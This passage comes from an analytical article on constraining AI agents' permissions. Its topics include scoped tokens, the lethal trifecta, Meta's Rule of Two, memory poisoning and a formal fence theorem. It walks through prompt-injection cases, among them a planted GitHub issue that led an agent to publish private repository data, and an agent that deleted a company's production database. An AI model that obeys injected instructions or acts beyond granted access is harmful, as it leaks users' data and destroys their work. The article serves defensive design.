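| Soft delete for 48 hours | Makes it reversible |
| Backups stored away from the volume | Makes it reversible, except for data newer than the last backup |

Abdelwahab wrote that the right scope already existed. That would be true if PocketOS wanted to manage domains in staging. If the domains belonged to its live service, the narrowest suitable token would have covered the production environment and, according to Railway's documentation, would probably have permitted the same deletion. Limiting the token's operations is the only change to the token itself that would have prevented the loss and still let PocketOS manage its live domains.

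Keeping every Railway credential out of the agent's reach would also have worked, but that is hard to do. Railway's command-line program stores a login session on the user's machine, and an agent that can read the user's files may find that too. In the four-step search, each credential the agent can find adds its permissions to the next round, regardless of what its owner intended it for.

Railway's server applies soft delete whichever token a request carries, so it covers even credentials that the customer has forgotten. But the service that relies on a deleted volume stays down until someone restores the volume. A customer who tried to reattach one learned, in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, that it is "effectively frozen" during the 48-hour window. Railway's support bot told shawn-gay, in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), that the restoration link goes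 to the account's email address. A company that loses a volume on a Friday afternoon could therefore miss the deadline if nobody reads that email over the weekend.

Someone replying to pig113-collab in *Database lost* added that nobody can recover a volume after a forced deletion. If an agent's token also permits forced deletion, the 48 hours give no protection. A receiving system can reverse only effects that stay within its control, so it can restore a volume but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

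### Borrowed authority and separate identities

The PocketOS agent acted with the authority of the account's owner. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's server treated the agent's request like one from a deployment script. If the agent had its own account, Railway could set separate limits on it, record its actions under the agent's name and cancel its access without locking out the owner. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, who argues that agents in production need separate accounts with narrow permissions.

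A separate account for the online shop's support agent might need access to every customer's record, because the agent serves them all. A customer could then persuade the agent to read a record that the customer has no right to see, which is the confused deputy problem again. The shop avoided this by having the harness use the customer's login to select the record.

An operator can combine the two by giving the agent only the authority that the agent, the user and the task have in common:

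A = A(agent) ∩ A(user) ∩ A(task)

Suppose the agent may refund up to $50, the customer may act only on her own orders, and the task concerns one lost parcel. The agent may then only refund up to $50 on that order. Railway applies part of this rule to apps that act for a user. The user chooses which projects to share with the app. If the app requests administrator access for a user with a lower role, Railway grants only the access of that lower role.

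Many services receive only one of the two identities, the agent's or that of the person it is acting for. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents. Amazon checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role, which limits what the agent can do, but the credential does not identify the person the agent is acting for. They also cite a 2026 industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They treat such survey figures as indicative.

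### Exchanging a task for a narrow token

An agent needs some credential to begin with, and if that one can do everything, narrow tokens add nothing. Surapani and colleagues propose separating the credential that proves which program is running from the credentials that authorise actions. If a user asks an agent to add a web domain, the exchange could go like this:

1. The harness proves its identity to an authorisation server with a credential that the hosting company does not accept.
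2. It presents evidence of the user's permission and requests authority to add one named domain to one service.
3. The authorisation server checks the request against the user's rights, the agent's limits and the task. If all three allow it, the server issues a token for that operation, valid for five minutes at the hosting company.
4. A broker, a program that runs where the agent cannot read its files or memory, attaches the token to the request and sends it.
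5. The hosting company checks the token and adds the domain. The model receives the result but never sees the token.

Standards exist for parts of this. OAuth, the system behind most "log in with" buttons, has published extensions for exchanging one token for another and for describing a transaction in detail. Surapani and colleagues say there is still no shared vocabulary for tasks. A server can interpret a general permission to add domains, but it has no standard way to interpret one that covers only the domain a particular customer asked for that morning.

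In the PocketOS case, the model wrote the token into the command it ran. Once a token is in the model's context, an attacker can use an injected instruction to make the model send it elsewhere, then use it long after the task ends. A broker prevents this, but it does not reduce what the token permits. If a broker had held PocketOS's account token and forwarded whatever the agent requested, the deletion would still have gone through.

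Railway also runs a Model Context Protocol server for agents. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that nobody has to store on disk. The agent can still do any harm that those tools allow with the access the user has granted, so Abdelwahab's claim that with predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

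Access through short-lived tokens can also be slower to cancel. Surapani and colleagues describe a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour, then cancels the task after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail. But when a user withdraws an app's access at Railway, tokens already issued can keep working until they expire, up to an hour later. Deleting one of Railway's long-lived tokens takes effect immediately. An operator who wants both short lifetimes and immediate cancellation needs a server that checks on every call whether access has expired or been cancelled.

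### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent often hands part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The authority should shrink or stay the same each time. If S₀ is what the user granted and Sₖ is what remains after k handovers, then each set should contain the next:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The main agent passes the booking to a sub-agent with authority to spend up to $1,500 on that trip. The sub-agent finds a fare of $847. It cannot book a different destination, but it could overpay by up to $653. If a second agent makes the payment, the sub-agent should pass on authority for only $847. That limit should apply to the second agent's total spending, or the agent could make the same payment repeatedly.

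Tokens called macaroons let each holder add a limit without asking the issuer. The issuing service uses a secret key to compute a signature s₀ for the original token. To add a condition c₁, such as "no more than $847", the holder computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

where HMAC is a function that uses s₀ as its key and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The holder passes on the token, the condition and s₁, but keeps s₀. The recipient can add further conditions in the same way but cannot remove c₁, because that would require s₀. When someone presents the token, the issuing service recomputes the signatures from its secret key and checks every condition.

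Narrowing a token limits only the authority that the token carries. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction, and the payment goes through with a valid credential. If the finance sub-agent has its own payment credential, narrowing the first agent's token would not prevent the payment. The sub-agent or the payment service would have to reject any request without evidence that the user had authorised payment.

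Surapani and colleagues found that two common arrangements do not narrow authority when it is delegated. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a collaborating agent runs with the permissions granted to a role, regardless of what the user delegated. The Model Context Protocol governs the connection between a client and a server and has no way to reduce authority across several agents.

### How much access companies grant

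In late May and early June 2026, the password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40 per cent of the developers let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ended. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them. About a quarter of developers wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, where an agent might find them.

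A third of the developers who used agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too much access. Those accounts include ordinary service accounts as well as agents, so the figure does not show how many incidents agents caused. The answers are also self-reported, and 1Password has a commercial interest in the problem because it is building a broker that issues credentials to agents. The survey supports the claim that broad, lasting access is common at large American firms, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm has followed.

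### Tasks that nobody can foresee

Narrow tokens will sometimes block legitimate work, since nobody can list a task's needs in advance. An agent sent to find out why a website is slow may need the server logs, then the database settings, then the account at the company that delivers the images. If its token covers only the logs, the agent stops and someone has to intervene. One administrator in the 1Password survey described a major outage, caused by an agent relying on an expired credential, that went unnoticed until things broke. If such failures happen often, developers issue broad tokens to avoid them.

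Surapani and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that developers will go around the rules if approved access is harder to get than unapproved access, and that frequent requests for approval lead people to click through them or choose "remember my approval". They offer several replies.

The most developed proposal is to let an agent's authority grow during a task. The agent starts with a narrow token and requests additional scope when the server refuses a call. The checks would depend on the risk. An agent could read low-risk material with a narrow token and a log, a server would check medium-risk operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions. When the system refuses a call, the user would see the operation, its arguments and the material that prompted it, and could approve it once, narrow it or confirm the refusal.

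Letting an agent request more scope makes a false refusal less disruptive, but somebody must be available to answer. An agent working overnight would have to wait until morning or do without. And if agents tend to prefer powerful tools to adequate ones, some requests will be unnecessary, so limiting harm will depend more on the reviewer's judgment.

Another approach is to prepare templates for common tasks, with permissions that someone has already reviewed. These work better for tasks such as issuing refunds than for open-ended investigations. A language model can also write the permissions. Surapani and colleagues cite PAuth as one such system, which obtains narrower permissions than ordinary OAuth consent does. But they warn that if the model that needs permission also decides what to permit, a manipulated prompt can lead it to grant itself broad authority.

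How often narrow tokens block legitimate work is still mostly unknown. Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always leave out the rate of false refusals, even though a system that refuses everything would score perfectly on preventing attacks. They want researchers to report the rates of false refusals and prevented attacks for the same realistic tasks, along with delays and the number of approvals people have to give. Their own paper is a review and includes no such measurements. The published Model Context Protocol already allows requests for more scope during a task, but they had no evidence of how widely developers have adopted this feature.

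## Harms that need several kinds of access at once

Narrowing a credential limits what an agent can do with one tool, but the agent can still do harm by combining tools that are each narrowly limited. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site that hosts software. The settings file contains a secret key, so the agent publishes the key too. They observed that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

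There was no attacker, and the user asked for both steps. Cutting off the agent's network access would have prevented the leak, but Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off restrictions that broad because they interfere with work. An inventory that lists only the worst effect of each tool will miss leaks like this one.

### The lethal trifecta

Stealing data by prompt injection takes three kinds of access, which Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent is open to theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out.

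Removing any one of these blocks the theft. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't instruct the agent. Without private data, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions but finds nothing to steal. Without a way to send data out, it may collect the data but can't deliver it. These limits work even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. But the rule that removing any one is enough applies only to theft by injection. The agent that published the key needed only private data and a way to send it out, so removing untrusted content would not have stopped it.

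The routes by which data can leave a system, which security engineers call sinks, are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can be a sink, even one that only loads an image. The agent can put stolen text in the image's address, and the attacker's server records the address when the request arrives. A link works the same way if the user clicks it, as in the Copilot case. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found such attacks since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the sink. They can't do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, because the private data may come through one company's tool and leave through another's.

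One tool can also supply more than one part of the trifecta. An inbox contains private messages, and anyone can send text to it. A tool that fetches web pages brings in strangers' text and sends out whatever the agent writes into the URL. The operator therefore has to check which kinds of access the tools provide together, even if there are only a few tools.

### A private repository in a public pull request

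GitHub runs a Model Context Protocol server through which agents can work on a user's projects. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers at the company, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, used it to make an agent leak private files. They ran the attack as a demonstration, on repositories they had set up for the purpose. (A repository holds a project's files and their history.)

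The user in the demonstration had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the planted issue, in which the attacker complained that the game's author was not widely recognised. To fix this, the attacker asked for a new chapter about the author, based on the introductory files of all the author's repositories, and for a list of the author's other projects. The attacker added that the author did not care about privacy.

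The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, and the agent did three things:

1. It read the issues on the public repository, including the planted one.
2. It read files in the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, on the public repository and included what it had found.

Anyone could read the pull request. It revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

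The user had permission to take all three actions, each of which is routine for programmers. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, requires the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

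A token valid only for the Pac-Man repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private files. Invariant Labs suggests a more flexible rule, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Once the agent had read the public issues, any request for a private file would fail. But the rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, and it covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that could also read the user's email could still publish it.

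GitHub later restricted the other two parts of the trifecta. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan what agents send to public repositories and block any call containing an exposed secret, such as a password or key. The scan would catch the key in the settings file but not a salary, and most users can bypass the block. In December, GitHub (2025) described a "lockdown mode" for public repositories, in which the agent sees only content from people with permission to change the project directly. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter covers issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. The filter would have kept the planted issue from the model, but it would also hide a stranger's genuine bug report, which the user may want the agent to read.

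### The Agents Rule of Two

An attacker who can't steal data may still be able to make an agent delete files or move money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such attacks. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. Meta based the rule on an earlier one from the developers of the Chromium browser. Their 2019 version, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), lets code combine at most two of the following three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

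| Property | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs |
| B | Access to private data | Access to private data or sensitive systems |
| C | External communication that could carry data out | Any external communication, or any change of state |

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a setting or an account balance. Suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records, but can't send anything out. The agent lacks one part of the trifecta, so an attacker can't use it to steal the records. But it has all three properties in Meta's rule, because deleting a record changes state.

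If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta advises against letting the agent work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the operator must have "another reliable means of validation".

Meta presents the rule as a measure to use until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses evidence that they can't yet. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence over repeated attempts, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences. For example, fixed attacks never got past the filter Model Armor, but automated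 adaptive attacks did 90 per cent of the time. Human attackers in a contest with 500 participants defeated every defence. These results are from 2025 and later filters may do better, but an operator who relies on a filter needs to know how it performs against an attacker who keeps trying.

### Email-Bot with each pair of properties

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email telling Email-Bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. Because Email-Bot has all three properties, it can read the instruction, collect the messages and send them.

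With B and C only, Email-Bot may read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam never reaches the model, so the attacker can't give it instructions. But Email-Bot still has full access to the inbox and can write to anyone, so it could send a private message to the wrong person by mistake. The restriction removes nothing from R(P), so it makes a malicious output less likely but doesn't rule out any harm by design. It also depends on the senders remaining trustworthy, because an attacker can reach the model through a friend's hijacked account or a message that a friend forwards.

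With only A and C, Email-Bot has no access to sensitive data or systems, so an attacker can still instruct it but can't steal private mail. Meta gives the example of a bot running in a test environment, where Meta expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact". Such a bot isn't very useful as a personal assistant, because the user's new mail is private. If the test environment allows real outgoing mail, an attacker could also use the bot to send spam or fraudulent messages to strangers.

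With A and B only, Email-Bot can read everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An attacker can no longer have the inbox forwarded to their own address. If the mail server enforces the list of recipients, Email-Bot cannot email the attacker even if it is tricked into trying. This restriction covers only email, so private text can still leak through an image address if the program that displays Email-Bot's summaries loads images from the web. Meta would let a travel assistant with the same two properties visit web addresses supplied by trusted sources, but not ones the assistant had constructed itself.

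Email-Bot can still do harm if it can email only trusted recipients. Meta mentions that an attacker could have it send phishing messages to the user's friends, who are likely to be on the trusted list. An injected instruction could also make Email-Bot forward a confidential message to the wrong colleague, or tell the user that a forged invoice is genuine. Having a person check drafts helps with the first two attacks if that person notices the problem. It doesn't help with the invoice, because Email-Bot can mislead the user without sending an email.

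Email-Bot can't do part of its job if it gives up any one of these properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that this is common because people want agents that read their data, take account of outside information and act on both. He reports that pilot projects have failed when agents were too constrained to be useful. An operator who can't give up any of the properties has to accept the combination and supervise it.

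McKerchar also writes that the best-known attacks are still mostly research demonstrations. He cites an April 2026 Google study that found injections in public web pages, ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. The study found that malicious attempts rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Because it counted attempts, the increase doesn't show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

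### Damage without private data

Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harms that the trifecta leaves out, but he later updated his November 2025 post with an objection. Meta's diagram labelled each overlap between two properties "safe", including the one between untrusted input and the ability to change state. Willison wrote that this pair can cause harm even without private data or sensitive systems, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

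An online shop might let an agent update its public help pages from suggestions that customers send in. The agent sees no private data, but an attacker could send a suggestion that makes the agent replace the shop's telephone number with the attacker's. Customers who rang for help would then give the attacker their card details.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. He explained that an agent without B may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but not "any systems that matter" for its user's security. On this reading, the help pages count as a sensitive system, so the shop's agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

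Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule consistent, but the rule's effect then depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. If B covers every system where a change could do serious harm, any agent that can make such a change has both B and C. For changes of state, the rule then means that an agent that reads untrusted text should not alter anything important without supervision. An operator who checks for B by looking only for secrets would wrongly approve the help-page agent.

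The list of sensitive systems also has to include those the agent can reach indirectly. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, links to Adnan Khan's account of an attack on the GitHub repository of Cline, a coding tool. The attack began with an injection in the title of an issue, which an AI agent read to sort incoming reports, and it reached Cline's production releases, the versions that users install. The access that matters is the final set P\* from the four-step search, even when the agent's task, such as sorting reports, seems to involve little access to anything important.

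Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's user. Another of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox, without the user's logins, and can fill in forms and send requests to any address. An injected instruction could make it flood someone else's website or post abuse there, which could harm other people without harming the user. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule does not address.

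### Harm without an injection

Meta says the rule also doesn't cover agent mistakes, invented facts, excessive privileges or the help an agent might give an attacker. It also excludes misinformation in the agent's answers, which Meta describes as a less serious result of injection. A design that follows the rule can still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

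The PocketOS deletion fits this description. Crane's account mentions no injected text, so on the facts he gives, the agent needed only B and C to delete the database, a combination the rule would have permitted.

### Memory between sessions

Meta's rule and Invariant Labs' one-repository rule both apply to a single session, because starting a new session with an empty context removes any untrusted text. Email-Bot could sort spam in one session without access to old mail and answer friends in another with full access. Meta also allows some changes within a session, such as cutting off outside communication before the agent opens internal systems.

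Separate sessions help only if nothing carries the untrusted text from one to the next. Many agents now have a memory, which stores facts, preferences and past experience for later use. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks through memory, describes the process in two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of session t, and U is the memory system's procedure for updating its store from Mₜ₋₁ to Mₜ. At the start of session t, the retrieval step ρ selects stored material cₜ that seems relevant to the new task xₜ. The attacker adds text once, to something the agent reads in one session, but cannot change the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in a later session.

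An operator can extend the Rule of Two to such an agent. Let aₜ be 1 if session t reads untrusted text directly and 0 otherwise. If all sessions share one store, any of them may retrieve text that an earlier one saved, so the operator should treat session t as having untrusted input whenever

Aₜ = max(a₁, …, aₜ) = 1

Private data can carry over in the same way, with Bₜ = max(b₁, …, bₜ). An agent that browses the web on Monday and handles private mail on Tuesday may have only two properties each day if the operator counts only its tools, but it has all three on Tuesday if the operator also counts its memory. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the agent may remember private details from Monday's mail while it browses on Tuesday.

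*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a case similar to Email-Bot's. A personal assistant saves a malicious instruction about how to do its work. Later, when it emails confidential information about the user's project, it adds an unauthorised recipient. If Email-Bot saved such an instruction while sorting spam, restricting a later session to mail from friends would not stop private information from reaching the attacker, even if the sender filter worked perfectly.

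The saved text may not look like an attack. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent reads a routine email containing hidden text and stores the text as a "user preference". When someone later makes a harmful request, the stored preference gives the agent a false reason to comply, and it leaks sensitive data. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that uses ordinary-looking documentation, with no harmful instruction, to lead the agent to record false examples of past success. The agent then imitates these examples on similar tasks until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory store.

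Waiting for old memory entries to fade may not work either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which later memory updates renewed the injected text. In another attack it covers, a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments.

All these attacks come from researchers, so they show that the route exists but give little evidence of how often anyone uses it. *MemHarmBench* (2026) also separates storing an unauthorised rule from following it later, since an agent may do one without the other. The formula for Aₜ doesn't include that distinction, so it tends to overestimate the risk, as does the search for reachable effects.

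Meta's post does not discuss memory. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of notes on the post, mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes an agent's internal state. If it does, an Email-Bot that reads both spam and private mail has all three properties as soon as it can save a note, even if it can't send anything.

McKerchar advises companies to treat every write to memory as a security event and log it. A log helps them trace an attack afterwards but doesn't stop one. A stricter approach is to give sessions that read untrusted text their own store, which sessions with private access cannot read. Email-Bot then could not use anything it had learned from strangers, including harmless facts such as a supplier's new opening hours. The operator would also have to separate any files, calendar entries and shared databases that one session can write and another can read, because they can carry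 the same text.

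## Withdrawing tools during a task, and what can be proved

Meta's Rule of Two lets an operator change an agent's access partway through a session, which helps when the agent needs a risky tool for only part of a task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task doesn't need. An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model follows it, the attacker gets the number.

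The operator could remove the fetch tool altogether, but other tasks may need it. Instead, the harness can withdraw the tool when the agent reads the email. A rule that withdraws tools for the rest of a task is a fence. If C is the set of tools the agent holds and F is the set the fence covers, reading untrusted text changes the agent's tools to

C′ = C \ F

which means everything in C that is not in F. The model can still request the attacker's page, but the harness refuses.

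The four-step search treats permissions as fixed for the whole task, so it would report that Alice's agent can send her account number to anyone. This is true even with the fence, because the agent holds both the number and the fetch tool before it reads the email, and the model could misuse them by mistake. A fence at the first untrusted read protects only against harm that starts with a stranger's text.

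### Choosing the actions before reading

Withdrawing a tool also blocks legitimate calls. If Alice wants the agent to answer the email, it can't do so once the harness has withdrawn the send tool. One way around this is to choose the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe several designs that do this. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can give reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that can do less.

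In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into actions from a fixed list and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for a password or payment method. Text planted in the order record can't mislead the model, because the model never reads the record. The model can still pick the wrong action, but the harm is limited to what the listed actions can do. With this list, a mistake sends a customer to the wrong page, but if the list included cancelling an order, the model could cancel one after misreading a complaint. The chatbot can't answer questions that depend on the record, such as why a parcel is late.

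The plan-then-execute pattern fixes the list of tool calls before the model reads any results. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar and then write an email to John Doe's address. Someone who plants an instruction in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but can change what the email says, because the model writes it after reading the calendar. John Doe might therefore receive a false schedule or a forged request for money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the pattern doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own prompt, which may include text copied from an attacker's website.

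### What counts as a leak

Dongol studies plan-then-execute agents that run under a monitor, the part of the harness that allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted text. The classical definition of security is noninterference, which requires any two runs that differ only in their secrets to look the same to the attacker. For an agent, this means that nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, whatever the attacker sends.

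Noninterference is too strict for a useful agent. Consider an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the times when the user is free. The user wants these replies, but they violate noninterference because they reveal information from a private calendar to anyone who sends a request. Security researchers often relax noninterference with a policy that lists what a program may release, but somebody would have to write such a policy for each task. Counting every obeyed injection as a failure would be too strict as well, though simpler. If an attacker's email tells the assistant to send the user's free times and it obeys, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

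Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. Nobody has to build the reference agent, because it exists only for the comparison. A leak is a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart. Let O(s, a) be what the attacker observes when the secret is s and the attacker sends a, and let O_ref(s, a) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s and s′,

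O(s, a) ≠ O(s′, a) for some a  ⟹  O_ref(s, b) ≠ O_ref(s′, b) for some b

The inputs a and b can be different. In an example called Meeting Reply, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent send the same calendar.

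In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and the injected instruction tells it to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so this is a leak. The agent obeys the attacker in both examples, but only Reset Code gives the attacker information that the task would never have revealed. In Meeting Reply, the instruction to send the calendar doesn't cause a leak, but a different injection might still cause one.

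An agent can also satisfy the definition while disclosing a whole secret. Suppose an agent lets anyone guess a secret code and replies whether the guess is right. For any two codes, some guess makes the reference agent reply differently. So if an injection makes the real agent send the whole code, this does not count as a new leak under the definition, although the attacker now needs one email instead of many guesses. Dongol gives a stricter version, uniform relative security, which does not let the reference agent's input depend on the secret, so this agent fails it.

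Neither version measures usefulness. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so a fence that stops the real agent from replying to Alice's email also stops the reference agent, and the comparison shows no difference. A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure but also useless. The operator has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### The fence theorem

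Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, under these conditions:

- When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call.
- Nothing restores those tools later in the run.
- Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the moment when it obeys can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answer to an earlier call.
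- The attacker is an event-level observer, who sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it but not their timing, and sees no refusals.

Under these conditions, the model can treat any untrusted text as an instruction and put any private data it holds into the call. The result also meets the stricter, uniform definition.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent waits. At every other step, the agents act identically and get the same response from the monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. Dongol used Claude Code to help generate the proofs, and Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked them. The check guards against errors in the reasoning, but a deployed agent may still differ from the one modelled in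 the proof.

The single-call condition matters because an injection that can do more might leak data through a call already in the plan. Suppose the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. An injected program could replace the stored email with the secret, and the planned call would send the secret to the attacker. The fence doesn't stop this, because the plan needs the send tool. A sandbox that discards the injected program's changes would prevent it, but in general the fence then has to cover the program's reads as well as its calls.

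The schedule condition may be hard to meet in practice. For example, an email could contain an instruction to fetch a page only if the account number is even. An ordinary harness also notifies the model when a call fails, and the model may then try something else. Dongol leaves for future work models that respond to secrets or refusals in this way.

The theorem also depends on how the operator built the system. Every call and every untrusted read must go through the monitor, and the fence must take effect before the text reaches the model. Showing Alice a summary must not load an image from the attacker's server. The attacker must be unable to write to any source the plan trusts, so the plan can't trust a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

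### When to raise the fence and when to lift it

A plan can also raise a fence itself by calling a lock, which withdraws the send tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock:

| Example | Position of the lock | What an injected call could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After the agent reads the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle Fence | After the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
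| Early Fence | Before the email | Nothing |

Putting the lock just before the agent reads the secret, as in Middle Fence, is too late, because the model can obey an injected instruction at any point once it has read that instruction. This placement would be natural in the work on computer processors from which Dongol took the idea of relative security, where a barrier goes just before the code that could leak.

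An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its withdrawn tools back. In one example, an agent reads a confidential report each day, posts it to Alice's own workspace and then reads an email. The send tool is restored when each new report arrives. On the second day, the first email is still in the model's context, so the model can follow its instructions and send the new report to the attacker. The operator can avoid this by restoring the tools only when a fresh session clears the context. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the proof also requires that the model not obey injections forever.

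Starting a fresh session does not stop SpAIware, an attack that Dongol models, because the attack persists in the agent's memory. Alice asks ChatGPT about a page, and the page plants an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction makes ChatGPT display an image whose address contains her messages. A fence can stop this if the monitor counts loading the memory as an untrusted read. But an agent that loads its memory at the start of every session would then lose the fenced tools before doing any work.

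Dongol also models the GitHub attack, in which a public issue led an agent to publish private files in a pull request. Withdrawing the pull-request tool when the agent reads the issue blocks the leak. But if the user wants the agent to fix the fault described in the issue, the fix may need a pull request, which would also be blocked.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An agent that has read untrusted text can still use a tool if a person approves, but the protection depends on what the person approves. In Tool Approval, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. Her approval permits the next use of the send tool, whatever the message says. If an attacker's email tells the agent to send private data, and the model obeys after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it, the data goes to the attacker and uses up the approval. The monitor then refuses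 Alice's reply.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call. An injected call succeeds only if it matches the reply she approved, so an event-level attacker receives only that reply. Dongol proves this for every injection that uses the send tool, provided the model doesn't obey forever.

An attacker who also observes timing can learn a little more. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call goes out one step earlier than the planned one would have, so the attacker can tell whether the two match. This is unlikely to matter for a long document, but it could reveal a secret that is just "yes" or "no".

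Limiting the number of calls has a similar weakness to approving a tool. If the monitor allows one message per run, an injected call can use that message to send the reset code, and the planned reply then fails. The plan can prevent this by having the agent send its own message before it reads any untrusted text. The allowance is then used up, so every injected message fails.

A list of permitted addresses can also leak information. Suppose the monitor lets the agent fetch only a newsletter. An injection could tell the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor blocks the attacker's page, but someone who can see whether the agent fetched the newsletter learns whether the secret is 0. The event-level definition doesn't cover this leak, because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between reads.

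### Harms and agents outside the theorem

Relative security concerns only what an attacker learns. An agent can count as relatively secure even when an injection hijacks it into deleting Alice's files or paying a false invoice, if the hijacking reveals nothing. A fence that includes the deletion and payment tools would block such calls after the read, but the theorem does not cover deletion or payment.

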